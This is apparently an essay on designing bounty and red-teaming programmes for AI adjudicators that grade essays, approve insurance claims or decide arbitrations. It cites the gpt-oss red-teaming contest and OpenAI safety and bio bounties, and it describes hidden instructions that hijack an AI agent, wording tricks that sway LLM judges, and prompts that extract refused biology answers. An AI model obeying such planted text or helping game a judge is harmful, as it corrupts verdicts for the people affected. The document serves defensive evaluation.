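More than 5,900 people took part, and the final ranking had over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The prize money averaged roughly $800 per entry, which is poor pay for up to three weeks of a team's work, so many entrants presumably wanted something besides money. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle, say in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that recognition often motivates competitors more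 than prizes do. Fifteen teams, including prize winners and honourable mentions, presented their results at a closing workshop, according to Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, describes the contest as part of a wider change in how the field evaluates models alongside rapid product releases. People could download the model on the day the contest opened, so a finding could improve later models but couldn't repair the copies already in use. By contrast, an adjudicator's operator usually controls the model's settings and can act on a report straight away.

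The scoring would need changes to suit an adjudicator. A problem affecting thousands of people scored only 2 out of 10 for breadth, and one affecting millions scored 5, so a flaw that let any student pass a regional exam would have scored poorly on that scale.

### Bounties from AI laboratories

Laboratories also run programmes that pay for individual reports. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that create a serious risk of abuse or harm but don't count as ordinary security flaws. One category covers text from a third party that reliably hijacks a user's AI agent. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with suggested fixes. SecurityWeek reports that other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy.

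A report of a hidden instruction in an essay might qualify for payment if the instruction reliably took over a teacher's AI agent. A report that the model gives higher marks to longer essays probably wouldn't, because nothing has been hijacked and there may be no simple fix.

The $7,500 reward is also just above the $6,500 that the exploit is worth to a clinic with 100 claims. A company with a few thousand claims would keep the exploit secret, because using it would be worth more than the reward.

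OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a larger reward for a narrower task. It promised up to $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions it was supposed to refuse. Only vetted applicants could take part, and a confidentiality agreement covered everything they wrote and found.

These programmes can improve the underlying model, but the laboratory can't fix flaws that come from the adjudicator's operator, who writes instructions, processes files and decides when a person steps in. Insurers, exam boards and arbitration bodies therefore need programmes of their own.

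### Why a wrong verdict is hard to prove

Someone who finds a software flaw can often demonstrate it by reading a file that should be private or crashing the program, and anyone can repeat the demonstration. But a student who says a model marked their essay too low has only an opinion about the essay, and the model may give a different mark on the next run.

Experts also disagree with each other. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that AI judges agreed with 83% of nearly 134,000 decisions by teachers comparing pupils' writing, which is about as often as teachers agree with each other. If any two teachers agree 83% of the time on which of two pieces is better, a panel of three will be split on about a quarter of the pairs. The operator could dismiss a report about any of those pairs as a matter of taste.

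Averaging the experts' views can hide the problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026) compared LLM judges with people on three benchmarks and found that when human raters disagreed, pooling their labels often made the models appear to match or beat people. With a fairer comparison, people did better overall on all three. An operator that relied on pooled labels could therefore conclude that its model was sound on the cases people were complaining about. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) makes a related criticism of popular tests for LLM judges, which often keep only the answer most people preferred and so don't show which cases have no agreed answer.

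A reporter can avoid much of this by showing that the verdict changed when nothing relevant did. Suppose the reporter says that arranging the information in a claim a certain way raises the chance of approval. The operator can rearrange a set of mock claims that way and run the model on both versions of each, without needing to know whether any claim deserved approval. If the model approves the rearranged versions significantly more often, either the order affects the verdict or the rewriting has changed the claims' merits.

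People have to rule out the second possibility. Experts could read a sample of the pairs, without knowing which version is which, and say whether they would decide the two differently. Their time would be the main expense. If three experts each spent half an hour on each of 50 pairs, at $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,500, while the model runs needed to detect a five-point effect would cost only about $16.

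This test is least reliable for insurance, because presenting a claim better can also mean providing better evidence. The experts would have to judge whether the insurer could openly cite the difference as a reason for its decision.

### A programme for an adjudicator

Hunters would need a test copy of the adjudicator that used the same model, instructions and file processing as the real one but decided only mock cases. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator already provides something close to this, but a party that finds a flaw with it has no particular reason to tell anyone. The operator should run the test copy on its own servers and record every submission, so that a hunter who found three exploits and reported only one would leave evidence of the other two.

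Mock cases are harder to write than they look because they can accidentally reveal the right answers. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest to find signals planted in radio telescope data, in which file dates revealed the answers because the organisers had processed the files in order. In another contest, competitors found a research paper that described the hidden test data. If an insurer wrote its deserving mock claims in March and its undeserving ones in April, hunters could learn to tell them apart by date and think they had found a flaw in the model.

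Sculley and colleagues recommend testing competition entries on data that didn't exist when competitors prepared them. In one coding competition, the organisers froze each entry for three months, then tested it on problems that had appeared during that time. An adjudicator's operator could likewise let hunters practise on one set of cases, accept their reports and then test each exploit on new cases.

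Human experts should decide the correct result for each mock case before anyone submits it. This is easier than for real disputes, because the people who write the case decide what happened, such as whether a subcontractor did extra concrete work, and how much of the proof to include. If the experts still disagree about a case, the operator should keep it for comparing two versions of the same file, because exploits have the most effect in borderline cases. The operator should use the clear cases to measure how often an exploit produces a plainly wrong verdict.

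Someone other than the operator should decide whether a report is valid, since the operator saves money by rejecting it. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, three randomly assigned judges reviewed each attempt, and two had to accept it. A programme that pays for flaws in an AI adjudicator could use the same rule and put the prize money in an independent account beforehand.

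The payment should depend on how much harm an exploit could do and how reliably it works. If a wording adds $100 to the average claim and filers would probably use it on 10,000 claims a year, it puts $1 million a year at risk. Paying 5% of that would give the person who reported it $50,000. A wording that worked on only one set of mock cases would earn much less. Staff and contractors shouldn't be eligible, because someone who writes the model's instructions could plant a flaw and have a friend report it.

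The programme should also pay for reports of flaws that harm people whose cases are valid. An insurer has a reason to reward a report that its model approves invalid claims, but a flaw that makes the model deny valid claims saves the insurer money. A regulator might have to require equal payments for both kinds of report. In arbitration, the operator may set its bounties too low because the losing party bears the cost of an exploit, while the operator mainly risks its reputation.

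Hunters need a written promise that the operator won't sue them or report them for fraud over anything they do on the test copy. People who find a flaw while filing real cases are harder to protect. A clinic that has used such a flaw on 1,000 claims has gained about $100,000 in undeserved payments, and reporting the flaw amounts to a confession. But if the operator let the clinic keep the money, its best strategy would be to use the flaw for as long as possible and report it just before somebody else did.

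Breidenbach and colleagues found a similar problem on blockchains, where a hacker could hold back a flaw and still claim the bounty by filing just ahead of an honest report. To prevent this, they hid honest claims until it was too late for the hacker to file first. An insurer could keep reports secret for the same reason. It could also waive penalties only for people who report within, say, 30 days of first using an exploit and return what they gained.

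A deadline for repair stops an operator from paying for silence and leaving the flaw in place. For example, the operator could have 90 days to fix the flaw, during which people would decide any case that showed signs of the exploit. If the operator missed the deadline, the hunter could publish that the flaw exists and how large it is, but not the wording of the exploit.

Finally, the operator should look for past verdicts that the flaw affected. If the exploit used hidden text, a program can search old files for it. If the exploit was a style of writing, honest filers will have used it too, so the operator would have to rerun old cases with neutral wording and have a person review any whose verdict changes. Rerunning cases requires keeping the old files and the old version of the model. Correcting the affected awards in arbitration would also require new rules, because the AAA's current rules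 allow only minor corrections soon after the award.

### Teaching attackers

A contest trains people to find exploits and may publish the best ones. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* analysed the leading entries in the Kaggle contest, and its researchers released their own code and data. Anyone who wanted to fool an LLM judge could learn from them.

OpenAI's biology programme vets applicants and keeps everything confidential. That is sensible for information that could help someone make a weapon, but complete secrecy suits an adjudicator less well. A contractor who lost a case because of an exploit can't ask for a review if nobody is allowed to tell her about it. Publishing the dates, the kind of cases affected and the size of the effect would help her without revealing the exploit's wording.

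The case for a bounty programme also depends on how much attackers need the help. The Kenya experiment paid people to game its rule so that the researchers could see how they would do it. An adjudicator's opponents may already be able to learn this themselves. Someone with many claims can compare payments, and authors can rewrite an abstract without access to the reviewer. When exploits are this easy to find, the operator probably learns more from a bounty programme than the cheats do. If an exploit would cost an attacker $50,000 to find, an open test copy could do more harm than good unless the operator watches it closely.

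### Trivial reports

Bounties also attract people who hope to be paid for very little, and AI makes it easy to write a plausible report. If experts spent two hours on each of 600 reports at $100 an hour, sorting them would cost $120,000. Automatically testing every report on mock cases first would cost about $9,600 in model runs, and experts would then review only the reports that passed.

Some useless exploits will pass the first test by luck. At the usual statistical standard, about 15 out of 600 would appear to raise the approval rate, but repeating the test on new cases would leave fewer than one on average. The operator could also charge a small deposit and return it if the exploit passes the first test, although even a small deposit may put off students.

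A real effect can be too small to matter. Paying reporters according to the harm a flaw causes addresses this, because a wording that adds 20 cents to a claim earns almost nothing. The gpt-oss contest scored novelty on the same 0–10 scale as severity, which makes sense for research, but an insurer losing money to a well-known trick should care much less about novelty.

### False reassurance

An operator may advertise that nobody has claimed its bounty for reporting flaws. That could mean that the adjudicator is sound, that few people looked for flaws, or that those who found one preferred to exploit it.

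*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) suggests making software bounty programmes more effective by inserting artificial flaws for hunters to find. An operator could do the same in the test copy of an adjudicator, for instance by instructing the model to favour claims that mention a certain document. The share of planted flaws that hunters found would also show how thorough the search had been. Suppose the operator plants 20 flaws, and hunters report four of them along with three real ones. They found a fifth of the planted flaws, so if the real ones are about as hard to find, there are roughly 15 real flaws, of which 12 remain. If hunters had reported 16 of the 20, three real finds would suggest that only about one was left.

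Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case this method makes the adjudicator look safer than it is. The operator should therefore plant flaws of varying difficulty and publish how many of them hunters found at each level.

The size of an unclaimed bounty also helps indicate who hasn't found a serious flaw. If nobody claims a $25,000 bounty in a year, then probably nobody who would accept $25,000 has found one. A billing company that expects to earn $650,000 by exploiting a flaw wouldn't report it for $25,000, so the unclaimed bounty doesn't show whether such a company has found one.
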